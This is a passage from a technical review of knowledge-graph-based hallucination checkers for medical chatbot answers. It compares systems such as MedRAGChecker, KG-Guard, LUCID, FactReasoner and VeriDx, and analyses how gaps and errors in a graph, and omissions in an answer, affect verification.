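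A low text weight, however, can make the checker reject a true claim. Suppose an answer correctly states that propranolol prevents migraine, and the retrieved text supports this with a score of 0.93. The graph contains both entities but no relation between them, and TransE gives the triple a plausibility of 0.05. The combined score is again 0.18, so the checker rejects the claim. The formula receives the same two numbers in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a contradiction from a gap in the graph. Falling back on the text would help, but a graph score of 0.05 and a text score of 0.93 open the gate, so MedRAGChecker combines them.

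A checker could record whether a low graph score comes from an explicit contraindication or a missing relation. Only the contraindication would justify overruling the text.

### Detectors that learn from the graph

The formulas above use fixed rules for how a path affects the score, but two systems from 2026 learn these rules from examples. Both use a graph neural network, which represents each entity as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list with information from neighbouring entities. After two rounds of updates, an entity's numbers reflect information from up to two steps away.

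Both were designed for answers drawn from a supplied graph. A program retrieves the part of a graph that seems relevant to a question, and a language model uses it to answer. The model can still choose the wrong entity or rely on its training instead of the graph.

#### KG-Guard

*KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) checks each entity that the language model gives as an answer. It marks which entities the question mentions and which ones the model chose, and adds a node for the question, connected to the entities the question mentions. After the network has passed information around this graph, a small classifier estimates the probability that each chosen entity is wrong.

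The network learns from answers labelled as right or wrong. It does not need access to the language model's internals or any further calls to a language model. It has about 358 million parameters, including the component that turns text into numbers, compared with 109 billion for Llama-4-Scout, the main model whose answers it checked.

The table gives F1 scores for finding wrong answers on three sets of general-knowledge questions. WebQSP and CWQ are in English and PUGG is in Polish.

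| Detector | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| RoBERTa, a text model trained on the same labels | 63.7 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, with ten samples | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5-mini as a judge, with the graph and the model's reasoning | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| Marking every answer as wrong | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

The advantage is large on WebQSP but small on CWQ and PUGG, where more than 71 percent of the answers were wrong and a detector could score 83.5 by flagging everything. The difference is clearer in the area under the precision-recall curve, which also reflects how well a detector ranks the answers. On that measure, KG-Guard scored 94.2 on CWQ and 90.0 on PUGG, compared with about 72 on each for flagging everything.

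Part of this performance comes from recognising which questions the language model tends to get wrong. A version that used only the question scored 81.7 on PUGG, two points below the full system in the same experiment. On WebQSP, removing the graph lowered the score by 11.4 points, so the graph mattered much more there.

Sawczyn and colleagues also told the language model which answers KG-Guard had flagged and let it try again. This raised the share of questions with exactly the right set of answers by about 17 percentage points. They trained a separate detector for every combination of language model, search method and answering system, because each combination makes different mistakes. Someone who changed the chatbot might therefore need to label new examples and retrain the detector.

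#### LUCID

LUCID, described in *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also uses the language model's internal attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. LUCID calculates how much attention each entity and relation in the supplied graph received while the model wrote its answer, and how similar each relation is to the question. A graph neural network combines these numbers with the graph's structure and gives one probability that the response contains a false or unsupported statement.

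In one example, the question is which business conference a company called PLS Inc sponsors. The supplied graph classifies an event called MarketMakers as a business conference. The language model chose Dealmakers Expo, another event with the same sponsor, because the name sounded like a business event. A checker that looked only for a link between the company and the event would have accepted this answer.

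To test LUCID, Zhu and colleagues had two people label each answer from three systems on three sets of questions. On average, 29.65 percent of the answers contained a hallucination. The researchers compared LUCID with 15 other detectors on the average of accuracy, area under the ROC curve and correlation with the labels. LUCID scored highest in all nine tests, but its lead was only 0.008 to 0.022 out of a maximum of 1, and some other detectors did better on individual components.

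Its accuracy averaged about 73 percent. Because roughly 70 percent of the answers had no hallucination, a detector that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate. The area under the ROC curve is more informative. It averaged 0.78, which means that an answer with a hallucination received a higher score than one without in about 78 percent of comparisons.

Replacing LUCID's attention weights with random numbers reduced performance much more than removing the similarity between relations and the question. Replacing its graph network with a network that ignores connections also reduced performance. LUCID's lead was largest with the system that retrieved the most densely connected graphs. With the other two systems, more than 90 percent of the retrieved graphs were sparse, which left LUCID less structure to learn from.

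#### Why free text is harder

Both detectors avoid much of the work that a free-text answer requires. KG-Guard receives answers that are already entities in the graph, so it does not need to split text into claims or link their terms. LUCID has the graph that the language model received and uses the model's attention weights to measure how the model used it. It could not do this in the propranolol example, because the chatbot answered from its own training or from ordinary documents, without a supplied graph. A company that sells access to a closed model may also not reveal the attention weights. LUCID would also give one probability for the whole answer, without identifying the claim about asthma as the problem.

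KG-Guard could help if someone turned the patient's question into one whose answers are entities, such as "Which drugs prevent migraine and are safe in asthma?" If the chatbot then listed propranolol, KG-Guard could judge that choice. It would need medical training examples, since the published tests used general knowledge, and a graph with the right facts close together. Its network has two layers, so it can use paths of up to two steps, such as the one from propranolol to asthma through the beta-blocker class. The path through the receptor and salbutamol takes three steps, which is too far for the network unless other links bring propranolol and asthma closer.

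## What does it mean when the graph lacks a claim?

Suppose a chatbot writes that a drug treats a rare disease, and the graph has entries for both but no relation between them. The claim may be false, or it may be true but missing from the graph, so a checker needs a rule for such cases.

Under the closed-world reading, anything missing from the graph counts as false. People read train timetables this way, assuming that no train runs at 3 a.m. if none is listed. Under the open-world reading, a missing statement is unknown, and a claim counts as false only if the graph contains something incompatible with it.

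| What the graph contains | Closed-world verdict | Open-world verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Supported | Supported |
| Something incompatible with the claim | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Neither | Contradicted | Unverified |

The 2015 method of Ciampaglia and colleagues came close to a closed-world reading, because they expected the graph to have neither a direct link nor a short path between the subject and object of a false statement. That is reasonable for capital cities, which Wikipedia covers almost completely. Medical graphs have many more gaps. They also record few negative facts, so they often contain nothing that could contradict a false claim. A graph may list the diseases a drug treats, but it rarely lists those for which the drug failed in trials. A contraindication can contradict a claim that a drug is safe for someone, but not a claim that it works.

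One medical fact usually doesn't exclude another. A person has only one birthplace, so a graph that records Paris contradicts a claim that the person was born in Rome. But a drug can treat many diseases, so a graph that records that propranolol prevents migraine doesn't contradict a claim that it treats something else. Under an open-world reading, many false medical claims will therefore be marked unverified. Negative claims can also be marked unverified even when they are true. González and colleagues give the example of an answer stating that a drug "is not associated with side effect Z". A graph that records only the side effects a drug does have cannot directly support that statement.

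Absence is still some evidence, and its strength depends on how complete the graph is. Let p be the share of claims that are true, and c the share of true claims that the graph records. If the graph records no false claims, the probability that a missing claim is false is

(1 − p) ÷ [(1 − p) + p × (1 − c)].

Suppose 90 of 100 claims are true and the graph records 70 percent of the true ones. The graph then lacks 37 claims, 27 true and 10 false, so a missing claim has only a 27 percent chance of being false. A closed-world checker would reject all 37. If the graph recorded 95 percent of the true claims, the chance would rise to 69 percent.

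Some parts of a medical graph may be complete enough for a closed-world reading. If a graph copies a regulator's full list of approved uses, a use missing from the graph was not approved on the date of the list. The drug might still work for that use, so the checker could reject a claim that the drug "is approved for" a condition but not a claim that it "treats" the condition.

### What checkers do with missing claims

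A claim can be missing because the graph lacks one of its entities, or because the graph has both entities but not the claimed relation between them. Existing checkers often treat these cases differently.

| Checker | An entity is missing | Both entities are present, but not the relation |
|---|---|---|
| FAITH | Leaves the claim out of the score | Scores the shortest path between the entities |
| TripleCheck | Checks the claim against text | Searches for documents that mention both entities, then labels the claim "unsupported" if they don't settle it |
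| MedRAGChecker | Uses the text verdict alone | Calculates a graph score, which is often low |

Zhou and colleagues describe FAITH's rule as conservative because it scores only claims for which the graph has reliable knowledge. But the score may leave out the claims that most need checking, because new drugs, rare diseases and everyday descriptions of symptoms are harder to match than common medical terms. The rule is less conservative when the graph lacks the claimed relation. The graph has more than 23 million relationships, so many pairs of entities will have some path between them, and the claim gets a score even if that path is irrelevant.

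TripleCheck follows the open-world reading more closely. González and colleagues list three possible explanations for a claim that the graph neither supports nor contradicts: new science, an unsupported assertion or a gap in the graph. When they tested TripleCheck on SciFact, they counted a claim as refuted only if the system found a contradiction, and as having too little information if it found neither a contradiction nor full support. A reader could still mistake the label "unsupported" for "false".

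MedRAGChecker's fallback gives every claim a verdict, but it judges unmatched claims from the passages alone, so the graph provides no protection if those passages are wrong or incomplete. A reader would need to see which verdicts relied only on text.

These rules can give the same answer different scores. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and the graph supports six, contradicts one and has no entries for the other three. The retrieved text supports two of those three. Leaving out the unmatched claims gives a score of six out of seven, or 86 percent. Counting only graph support gives 60 percent, and falling back on the text gives 80 percent. A score means little unless the checker also reports how many claims it could match.

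### Did better coverage reduce contradictions?

Ji and colleagues tested MedRAGChecker with DRKG, which covered 62.7 percent of entity pairs, and with BioPortal, which covered 94.2 percent. With text alone, the checker labelled 29.2 percent of claims as contradicted. This share rose to 34.2 percent with DRKG and fell to 25.2 percent with BioPortal. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage.

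A graph with many gaps could plausibly lead MedRAGChecker to report false contradictions. MedRAGChecker replaces the text model's score for "supported" with the combined score, leaves the scores for "contradicted" and "unverified" unchanged, and picks the verdict with the highest score. Suppose the text model gives a claim 0.50 for supported, 0.30 for contradicted and 0.20 for unverified. If a missing relation lowers the supported score below 0.30, the verdict becomes "contradicted", even though the checker has found no new evidence against the claim.

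The January 2026 version of the paper, which used only DRKG, contains signs of this. The table below gives its results with GPT-4.1 as the text checker. The unverified share is what remains after subtracting the supported and contradicted shares from the total.

| Generator | Contradicted, text alone | Contradicted, with DRKG | Unverified, text alone | Unverified, with DRKG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
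| Med-Qwen2-7B | 21.8% | 18.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 18.1% | 23.0% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Meditron3-8B | 20.6% | 33.2% | 21.2% | 0% |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B | 38.8% | 77.8% | 38.0% | 0% |

For three of the four generators, adding the graph left no claims unverified. With PMC-LLaMA-13B, almost the entire unverified share moved to "contradicted". In effect, the checker treated claims missing from the graph as false, which is a closed-world reading.

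However, these results cover only claims that the checker had matched to DRKG, so missing entities cannot explain the increase, although missing relations or poor scoring could. Coverage of entity pairs doesn't measure missing relations, since a graph can contain both propranolol and migraine without connecting them.

#### Where the averages come from

The main figures, 29.2 percent for text alone and 34.2 percent for DRKG, match the January averages for the same four generators when small medical models checked the text. Most of the increase comes from PMC-LLaMA-13B, whose contradicted share rose from 57.3 to 73.4 percent. Human raters gave its answers only 1.35 out of 5 for correctness. The coverage figure of 62.7 percent, however, matches the average for only the other three generators. The later version's main table also has only three generators, and averaging its results gives different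 figures.

| Evidence | Pair coverage | Contradicted, main figure | Contradicted, average of three generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | – | 29.2% | 19.9% |
| DRKG, all matched claims | 62.7% | 34.2% | 21.1% |
| BioPortal, all matched claims | 94.2% | – | 20.4% |
| BioPortal with the gate | 94.2% | 25.2% | 15.0% |

When the system combined text and graph scores for every matched claim, the two graphs differed by only 0.7 percentage points, even though BioPortal covered 50% more pairs. Most of the gap between the graphs appeared when Ji and colleagues added the gate, the rule that restricts when the graph can affect a verdict, and they reported results with the gate only for BioPortal. The size of the gate's effect is uncertain because elsewhere they put it at 0.7 to 2.4 points. They also scored the two graphs by different methods.

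The gate does not fully explain the fall either, because it can only lower a claim's support. The conversion back to three verdicts might explain it. Suppose the text model gives a claim 0.45 for supported, 0.50 for contradicted and 0.05 for unverified. The formula that combines text and graph uses log-odds, which are −0.20 for a probability of 0.45. If the system compares that with the ordinary logarithm of the 0.50 for contradicted, which is −0.69, it chooses "supported" even if the graph adds nothing. The paper doesn't specify the scales precisely enough to tell whether this happened.

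A better test of coverage would keep the scoring and the gate fixed and remove BioPortal entries at random until BioPortal covered only 62.7 percent of the pairs. If coverage were the cause, the share of contradicted claims should rise as entries were removed.

#### Is a lower share better?

The fall from 29.2 to 25.2 percent in the share of claims reported as contradictions could mean fewer false alarms, more missed errors or some of both. A checker that never reported a contradiction would bring the share down to zero but miss every dangerous claim. The text checker was already weak at detecting contradictions, with an F1 score of 41.3 against GPT-4.1's labels.

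Those labels are uncertain too. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o judge the same claims and passages for MedRedQA, a set of medical questions from Reddit. The two models agreed on only 32.1 percent of the labels. For answers by Med-Qwen2-7B, GPT-4.1 marked 52.1 percent of claims as contradicted and 16.5 percent as unverified, while GPT-4o marked 5.6 percent as contradicted and 81.7 percent as unverified. So the models differed largely over whether to mark a claim as contradicted when the evidence was insufficient, although both were instructed to treat insufficient evidence as neutral. On research questions, they agreed on 96.2 percent of the labels.

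A graph's effect also depends on the type of claim. In the January version, adding DRKG raised the overall share of contradicted claims but lowered the safety error rate for all four generators, from an average of 35.2 to 28.4 percent. Ji and colleagues define this rate as the share of contradicted verdicts among safety-critical claims, such as those linking drugs to diseases or side effects. The rate doesn't measure whether the verdicts were right, but their breakdown of changed verdicts shows that the graph usually corrected those about side effects and drug treatments and made some about lifestyle advice worse. This supports using the graph selectively.

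### What the human study measured

Ji and colleagues also compared the verdicts with human labels on claims where, according to the paper, adding the graph changed the decision. The text-only verdicts agreed with the annotators 63.4 percent of the time, and the combined verdicts agreed 69.8 percent of the time.

The two agreement rates add up to 133.2 percent, so both verdicts must have matched the human label for at least 33.2 percent of the claims. Two different verdicts cannot both match one label, so the rates must include claims whose verdict stayed the same. One possible explanation is that Ji and colleagues included claims whose support score crossed a threshold among the changed decisions, and such a claim could keep the same label.

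The January version adds that the graph corrected 31 percent of the decisions. If this means that the text-only verdict was wrong and the combined verdict was right, the graph must also have made some verdicts worse:

31.0 − (69.8 − 63.4) = 24.6 percent.

The later version gives the number of claims as 86, so the graph would have corrected about 27 verdicts and made about 21 correct ones wrong. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly half the time. The 31 percent is also hard to reconcile with the correction rates of 68 and 72 percent for drug claims, because the January study sampled safety-related claims too.

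The study's annotators had to judge each claim using only the retrieved passages, so their labels measured whether the passages supported a claim, not whether it was true. If the passages seemed to support a dangerous statement and the graph correctly led the checker to reject it, that rejection would have counted as a mistake. The study may therefore underestimate how much a graph helps to find false claims. But annotators could also see the best-matching triple, which could have influenced them in the graph's favour.

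The January version reports the same two agreement rates for DRKG. Identical results for BioPortal would be surprising, because a different graph with a different gate would normally change a different set of verdicts. The study cannot show that BioPortal's lower share of contradictions made the checker more accurate.

### When the graph is wrong

Under an open-world reading, a true claim is not judged false just because the graph lacks it. This reading does not help when the graph contains an error, because a false triple can support a false claim or contradict a true one.

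Zhou and colleagues tested how FAITH performs when its graph, UMLS, has gaps or errors. They deleted 20 percent of the relations at random, deleted 20 percent of the entities along with their relations, or added 20 percent more relations that were random and false. FAITH performed worse when they deleted entities or added false relations. They do not report a decline from deleting relations alone.

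Deleting entities does more damage than deleting relations, partly because a claim needs two entities. If each has an 80 percent chance of surviving, both survive in 64 percent of cases, so FAITH can no longer score 36 percent of the claims it could match before. Removing 20 percent of entities also removes about 36 percent of relations, since each relation connects two entities. When only relations are missing, FAITH can often find another path between the entities.

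FAITH uses only the shortest path between two entities, so a false relation can create a shortcut that replaces a longer, correct path. Increasing the number of relations in UMLS by 20 percent adds about 4.6 million false ones. UMLS has 3.4 million concepts, so any particular pair still has less than a one in a million chance of receiving a direct false link. Most of the harm must therefore come from false steps within longer paths.

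Real errors are not random, though. A graph is more likely to lack new drugs than old ones, and an outdated source can introduce the same kind of error many times. When Zhou and colleagues also ran FAITH with two other graphs, PrimeKG and OGBL-biokg, the ranking of the language models stayed the same but performance changed. Rankings average over many claims, so they can stay the same despite errors that would matter to an individual patient.

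In *BioKGBench*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for errors in part of the Clinical Knowledge Graph, which combines data from many biomedical databases. That part has 484,955 entities and almost 19 million relationships. They compared 225 items with research papers and with databases that were current in May 2024, and found 96 problems. Of 100 checks on entities, 29 found an obsolete entry or a wrong or incomplete detail. Of 125 checks on relations, 67 found either a recorded relation that outside evidence did not support or an established relation that was missing from the graph.

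Lin and colleagues built this collection to test AI agents, so the 43 percent is not an estimate of the graph's overall error rate. The collection does show that a widely used graph has both gaps and false entries. Lin and colleagues attribute the errors to the way people build such graphs. The builders copy entries from source databases, and the copies stay unchanged when the originals are later corrected or deleted.

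A graph that a language model extracts from papers may also lack a claim because that model missed it, even if the papers state it clearly. *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus* describes an experiment in which four language models processed the same 9,978 abstracts about immune checkpoints, which are molecules that restrain the immune system. All four used the same prompt and list of entity types. Their 140,462 triples formed a combined graph of 95,981 links, compared with the roughly 35,000 it would have had if all four had found the same triples. On average, fewer than two of the four models found each link.

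Wu and colleagues use the term "knowledge drift" for entries that become outdated as science or terminology changes. They argue that someone has to compare old versions of a graph, not just keep them, to find out which meanings have changed. They also recommend recording the source, extraction method and type of evidence for each statement. A checker could then give less weight to a relation that software extracted from a single old abstract than to one from a current drug label.

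Neither a missing triple nor a single recorded one represents a contested finding well. If two trials have conflicting results on whether a drug works, a graph that includes only one makes the question look settled. Wu and colleagues recommend marking conflicting evidence in the graph itself. González and colleagues treat a contradiction in their graph as a sign that a claim may be contested. A checker that keeps only its highest score, as MedRAGChecker does with BioPortal, would hide the disagreement.

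## Why can a medical answer be wrong when every triple in it is true?

Suppose the chatbot in the propranolol example tells the woman with asthma only that propranolol prevents migraine, that it is a beta-blocker, and that doctors often prescribe it to people with frequent migraines. It no longer claims that the drug suits her. A checker splits the reply into three triples, finds good evidence for each and gives the answer a full score. But the woman asked whether she could take propranolol, and she will probably read the reply as a yes.

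The reply is dangerous because of what it omits and what the patient will conclude from it. Better extraction, entity linking or coverage would not help, because all three verdicts are already correct.

### Six kinds of error

The propranolol reply leaves out that the drug is contraindicated in asthma. A checker that checks one triple at a time never looks up asthma, because the reply doesn't mention it. To catch the error, the checker would need the patient's question and a list of the drug's contraindications.

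Other answers combine facts about two different things as if they were one. A chatbot might write that insulin works for about 24 hours and that people inject it just before meals. The first statement is true of long-acting insulins such as glargine, and the second is true of rapid-acting ones such as lispro. Someone who injected a full dose of glargine before every meal could take a dangerous overdose. If the checker links both statements to a general entry for insulin, both pass. To catch the error, it would have to identify which insulin each statement describes and detect that they differ.

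An answer can also apply a general rule to the wrong patient. Metformin is a standard first drug for type 2 diabetes, so a medical graph will support an answer that recommends it to someone with the disease. But patients with severe kidney disease should not take metformin, because it can build up in the body and contribute to a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The woman with asthma mentioned her condition, but if a patient doesn't mention his kidney disease, the checker can learn of it only from his medical record.

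Some answers are wrong because they present an association as a cause. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, tend to have fewer heart attacks, and niacin, a B vitamin, raises HDL. Both triples are true, but they don't show that niacin prevents heart attacks, and large trials in people who were already taking statins found no such benefit. A checker that scores paths could still count the chain from niacin through HDL as support for the claim. To catch the error, it would need evidence about what happens when people take niacin.

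A correct conclusion can rest on a false reason. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman to avoid propranolol because it lowers blood pressure. Propranolol does lower blood pressure, and she should avoid it, so the triples and the advice all pass. But given that reason, she might later think timolol eye drops for glaucoma are safe, since they usually have little effect on blood pressure. Timolol is also a beta-blocker and can provoke an asthma attack. To catch the false reason, a checker would need information about how beta-blockers affect the airways and would have to compare it with the reason in the answer.

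Finally, an early error can make later steps wrong. For example, a chatbot might diagnose a patient's sore throat as viral, explain that antibiotics don't work against viruses, and advise against them. If the infection is bacterial, that advice may be wrong, even though the statement about antibiotics is true and the advice follows from the diagnosis. A medical graph contains nothing about this patient's throat, so the checker marks the false diagnosis as unverified and passes the rest. A throat swab could show that the diagnosis is wrong, but the checker would also have to detect that the advice depends on it.

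### True facts about the wrong thing

Researchers have measured the second problem, joined facts, in general text. Chiang and Lee (2024) found in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that models such as Llama-chat can combine verifiable facts into paragraphs that are false as a whole, because the facts belong to different entities with the same name. FActScore and citation recall, which measures how well citations support a text, both overestimated the accuracy of these paragraphs. Chiang and Lee therefore designed D-FActScore, a version of FActScore for text with ambiguous names. Four widely used open-source models scored over 10 percent lower on it than on the original.

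Newer models may mix up people less often, but FActScore would still have this weakness because it assumes that a paragraph is true if every fact in it is true.

Adding a distinguishing detail to each claim, as Gunjal and Durrett do for ambiguous names, would not be enough to catch this error. If a checker specified "long-acting" and "rapid-acting" in the insulin claims, both would be clear and true, but the checker would still have to detect that the answer presents them as facts about the same product.

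The order in which an answer mentions events can also mislead. If a patient developed a rash on Monday and started an antibiotic on Tuesday, the antibiotic did not cause the rash. But an answer that mentions the antibiotic before the rash suggests an allergy. The triples (patient, took, antibiotic) and (patient, developed, rash) are the same in either order, so a checker would need the dates.

### Sharing evidence between claims

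Most text-based checkers retrieve passages about each claim and compare the claim only with those passages. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) instead compares every claim with all the passages retrieved for the answer, and can also compare the passages with one another. It then combines these comparisons in a probability model and accepts a claim if it is more likely to be true than false.

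Suppose one passage supports a claim with a probability of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a probability of 0.9. If the system treats both passages as completely reliable and has no prior opinion about the claim, the two possibilities have these weights:

claim true: 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08

claim false: (1 − 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.18

The probability that the claim is true is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31. FactReasoner also allows a 1 percent chance that each passage is wrong, which raises the result to 0.32. When the paper's example adds a third passage that contradicts the one opposing the claim, the probability rises to 0.59, so the system accepts the claim.

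Marinescu and colleagues tested three versions on 157 biographies with human labels. The table gives F1 scores with two models for judging whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim.

| What the system compares | Small entailment model | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim with its own passages | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Each claim with all passages | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| The same, plus passages with each other | 0.53 | 0.83 |

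FActScore's method reached 0.73 with the same Llama model. The gain came from sharing passages between claims, because a passage retrieved for one claim often settled another. Comparing the passages with each other added nothing, since most of the relations it found were between passages that agreed. Sharing passages made the small model's results worse, raising the average number of claims it marked as contradicted from 5 to 16 per biography. On question sets without human labels, FactReasoner performed about as well as its competitors.

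The method also takes a lot of computation. An answer with 31 claims and three passages per claim could require almost 2,900 comparisons, or more than 11,000 if the system also compares the passages with each other.

Sharing evidence would help with the original propranolol answer. A search for "propranolol is a beta-blocker" might return the drug label, and the system would compare the label with the claim that propranolol suits a patient with asthma. But FactReasoner has no direct links between claims, so it cannot test whether one follows from another. The careful reply would still pass, because it contains no claim that the label contradicts.

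*GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines facts using a graph neural network. A language model extracts one graph from the text being checked and another from a source document. The network turns each graph into numbers, and a second language model takes these numbers and both texts and judges in a single call whether the document supports the text. One of the paper's medical cases required two triples about Dr Erica Pan. One identified her as California's state epidemiologist, and the other recorded that she recommended pausing the use of a COVID-19 vaccine. The network gave both high weights.

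Across seven benchmarks, GraphCheck raised the average balanced accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 65.3 to 71.1 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 73.6 percent without the graphs. The benefit was greatest for long documents. Accuracy rose from 60.1 to 72.9 percent on one set of news summaries and from 85.7 to 89.4 percent on SciFact. But it fell from 76.9 to 73.6 percent on PubHealth, a set of health claims whose source texts are about a quarter as long as those for the news summaries. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra information may interfere when a model can already handle the text.

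The graph network had learned from about 14,000 synthetic examples, while the plain Llama model had no such training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graphs. The method also depends on which details the extractor keeps. In one example, a graph that omitted the reason for a cancelled exam led to the wrong verdict. Like GraphEval, GraphCheck measures whether a text agrees with a source document, not whether it is true.

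### Checking the steps of an argument

A checker can use a curated graph to help test a line of reasoning by comparing the steps with paths in the graph. Xiang and colleagues built VeriLLMed to do this for medical diagnoses. They selected 530 exam questions about diseases and symptoms, and GPT-5-mini answered each with a chain of entities and relations leading to a diagnosis. For comparison, they searched the knowledge graph iBKH for the shortest paths from the findings in each question to the correct diagnosis. A language model then removed paths that didn't fit the case.

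VeriLLMed looks for three kinds of error. In the table, "A reaches B" means that the graph contains a path from A to B.

| Error | Condition |
|---|---|
| Missing | The model omits a finding on a reference path. The finding reaches the correct diagnosis but not the one the model chose. |
| Relation | The model moves from A to B, but A does not reach B. |
| Branch | The model moves from A to B. A reaches the correct diagnosis, but B does not. |

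Many weak steps meet these conditions, because a path of any length counts and the links between diseases and symptoms run in both directions. If the graph records fever as a symptom of both pneumonia and malaria, a path through fever connects the two diseases, and a step from either one to the other passes. A relation error therefore means that the graph has no path at all from one entity to the other, which may be because the graph is incomplete. In one case, VeriLLMed flagged many steps from itching to skin diseases, where the reference paths led to autoimmune and chronic organ diseases. Itching is a real symptom of many skin diseases, so some of these flags may be due to missing links.

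The system can still reveal patterns across many questions. One developer noticed that GPT-5-mini often failed to use fever to rule out infections when the correct diagnosis was an inflammatory disease. Adding examples of such cases to the prompt corrected all eight wrong answers with this pattern and raised accuracy from 81.5 to 84.3 percent. Those eight answers account for only 1.5 points of the 2.8-point gain, so almost half of the net gain came from other questions. Xiang and colleagues present this as a demonstration, not a controlled test, and do not report how often the flagged errors were real.

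VeriLLMed also needs the correct diagnosis in advance, which is available when a developer tests a model on exam questions but not when a checker examines an answer to a patient.

Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCEG*, address answers that are correct for the wrong reason, but as a way to train models. They reward a model for following a reference chain of reasoning as well as for reaching the right answer. Two of their measures are

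structural correctness = reference triples in the answer ÷ all reference triples

chain completeness = reference triples in the largest connected group ÷ all reference triples.

Suppose the reference chain for avoiding propranolol in asthma has four triples: propranolol is a beta-blocker, beta-blockers block beta-2 receptors, blocking these receptors narrows the airways, and narrowed airways cause an asthma attack. An answer that omits the narrowing step has three of the four triples, so its structural correctness is 0.75. The omission splits the remaining triples into a group of two and a group of one, so its chain completeness is 0.50. The answer that gave blood pressure as the reason would score zero on both measures, even though its advice is correct.

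However, both formulas count only the reference triples that an answer includes. An answer could contain the full chain and add a false step without losing points. The reference chains also come from explanations that a language model wrote for questions with known answers, so a post-hoc checker could not calculate these scores for a new question.

### When later steps inherit an error

*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) labels a step wrong if it states a false fact, even one repeated from an earlier step. A valid inference from a false premise is not labelled wrong for that reason alone. Under this rule, the diagnosis in the sore throat example would count as wrong, but the advice against antibiotics would be accepted.

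In the paper's example, an exam question asks what ultrasound shows about blood flow in the leg veins. The correct answer is a single-phase pattern. The model's first four steps contain no errors, but the fifth describes the flow as having three phases. The sixth contains a made-up mechanism to explain this, and the seventh repeats the false claim and ends with the wrong option. All three count as errors because each contains a false statement.

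Labelling steps independently helps locate the original mistake, but it can leave a dangerous conclusion marked as correct. A checker could avoid this by recording which steps depend on which others. If the viral diagnosis failed, the checker would mark the advice against antibiotics as unverified, even though the inference from the diagnosis to the advice was valid.

PULSE reads the generator's hidden states, the numbers that the model calculates at each layer, and does not use a knowledge graph. Zhao and colleagues found that these numbers tend to change more erratically from layer to layer when a step contains a factual error. They trained a small classifier on the size and direction of the changes, using 4,348 steps that a GPT model had labelled. Two graduate students checked and corrected some of the labels.

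The test of PULSE used 300 other medical exam questions, and 36 percent of the reasoning steps contained an error. With Qwen2.5-7B, PULSE caught 86 percent of the wrong steps, but about half of the steps it flagged contained no error. Like LUCID, PULSE needs access to the generator's internals.

When PULSE flags a step, it searches for evidence and has the model rewrite the step. This raised Qwen's accuracy on the 300 questions from 57.0 to 81.7 percent, with an average of 2.75 searches per question. Searching at every step raised accuracy to 85.3 percent, with an average of 5.06 searches per question. But GPT-5.1 had access to the exam questions, the correct answers and a model's reasoning when it wrote the searchable facts. Zhao and colleagues removed statements that revealed answers, but the collection still matched the questions unusually well.

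Public sources gave much weaker results. On 500 clinical cases, searching a set of medical textbooks lowered accuracy from 51.4 to 47.6 percent. On 600 questions from another exam, searching a better-matched collection raised accuracy from 61.7 to 63.5 percent. Knowing which step is wrong therefore helps only if the evidence to correct it is available.

### What a diagnosis requires

*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) checks for omissions against the tasks a doctor would have to complete before accepting a diagnosis. If a model suggests a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, it should look for evidence of a clot, assess the risk and consider other causes of breathlessness. VeriDx marks each of these tasks, called obligations, as satisfied, unresolved or violated.

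The obligations come from a profile of each disease, which lists its typical features, findings for and against it, similar diseases to rule out, missing information to ask about, essential tests, and conditions for settling on the diagnosis. A language model extracted the profiles from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on lung disease, and physicians reviewed them. If the patient's record doesn't mention a finding, VeriDx treats it as unknown instead of absent, which corresponds to an open-world reading.

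An obligation requires the reasoner to deal with a particular issue for a particular patient, whereas most of a drug's listed contraindications are irrelevant to any one patient. For example, recommending propranolol could create an obligation to find out whether the patient has asthma. If she has already said that she does, a reply that ignores her asthma would violate that obligation.

Cao and Chen used 188 real lung cases, each divided into three stages. At the first stage, a model lists possible diagnoses and orders tests. It then receives results only for the tests it ordered, updates its list and orders more. At the end, it gives a final diagnosis and a treatment plan. An early omission can therefore leave later steps without evidence, such as the results of a scan the model never ordered.

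To measure how much early errors matter, they replaced some of the models' intermediate work with specialists' work. The table gives the accuracy of the final diagnosis for three models that could also process the medical images.

| Work supplied by specialists | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| First list of diagnoses and tests | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
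| Both lists of diagnoses and tests | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The large improvement in the last row overstates the effect of inherited errors. By the second stage, a specialist's list has probably narrowed the possibilities to a few diagnoses, including the correct one, so the model has much less to do. The improvement in the middle row, only 0.06 or 0.07, is a better indication of that effect.

VeriDx can also revise the model's lists. It may remove a diagnosis only if there is explicit evidence against it, and it can add missing diagnoses and tests. With GPT-5.5, this raised the score for updating diagnoses after new evidence from 0.30 to 0.68, the score for planning tests from 0.24 to 0.64, and the score for the final diagnosis from 0.60 to 0.71. A language model gave these scores to the revised answers, so they don't establish how often VeriDx was right when it marked an obligation as violated.

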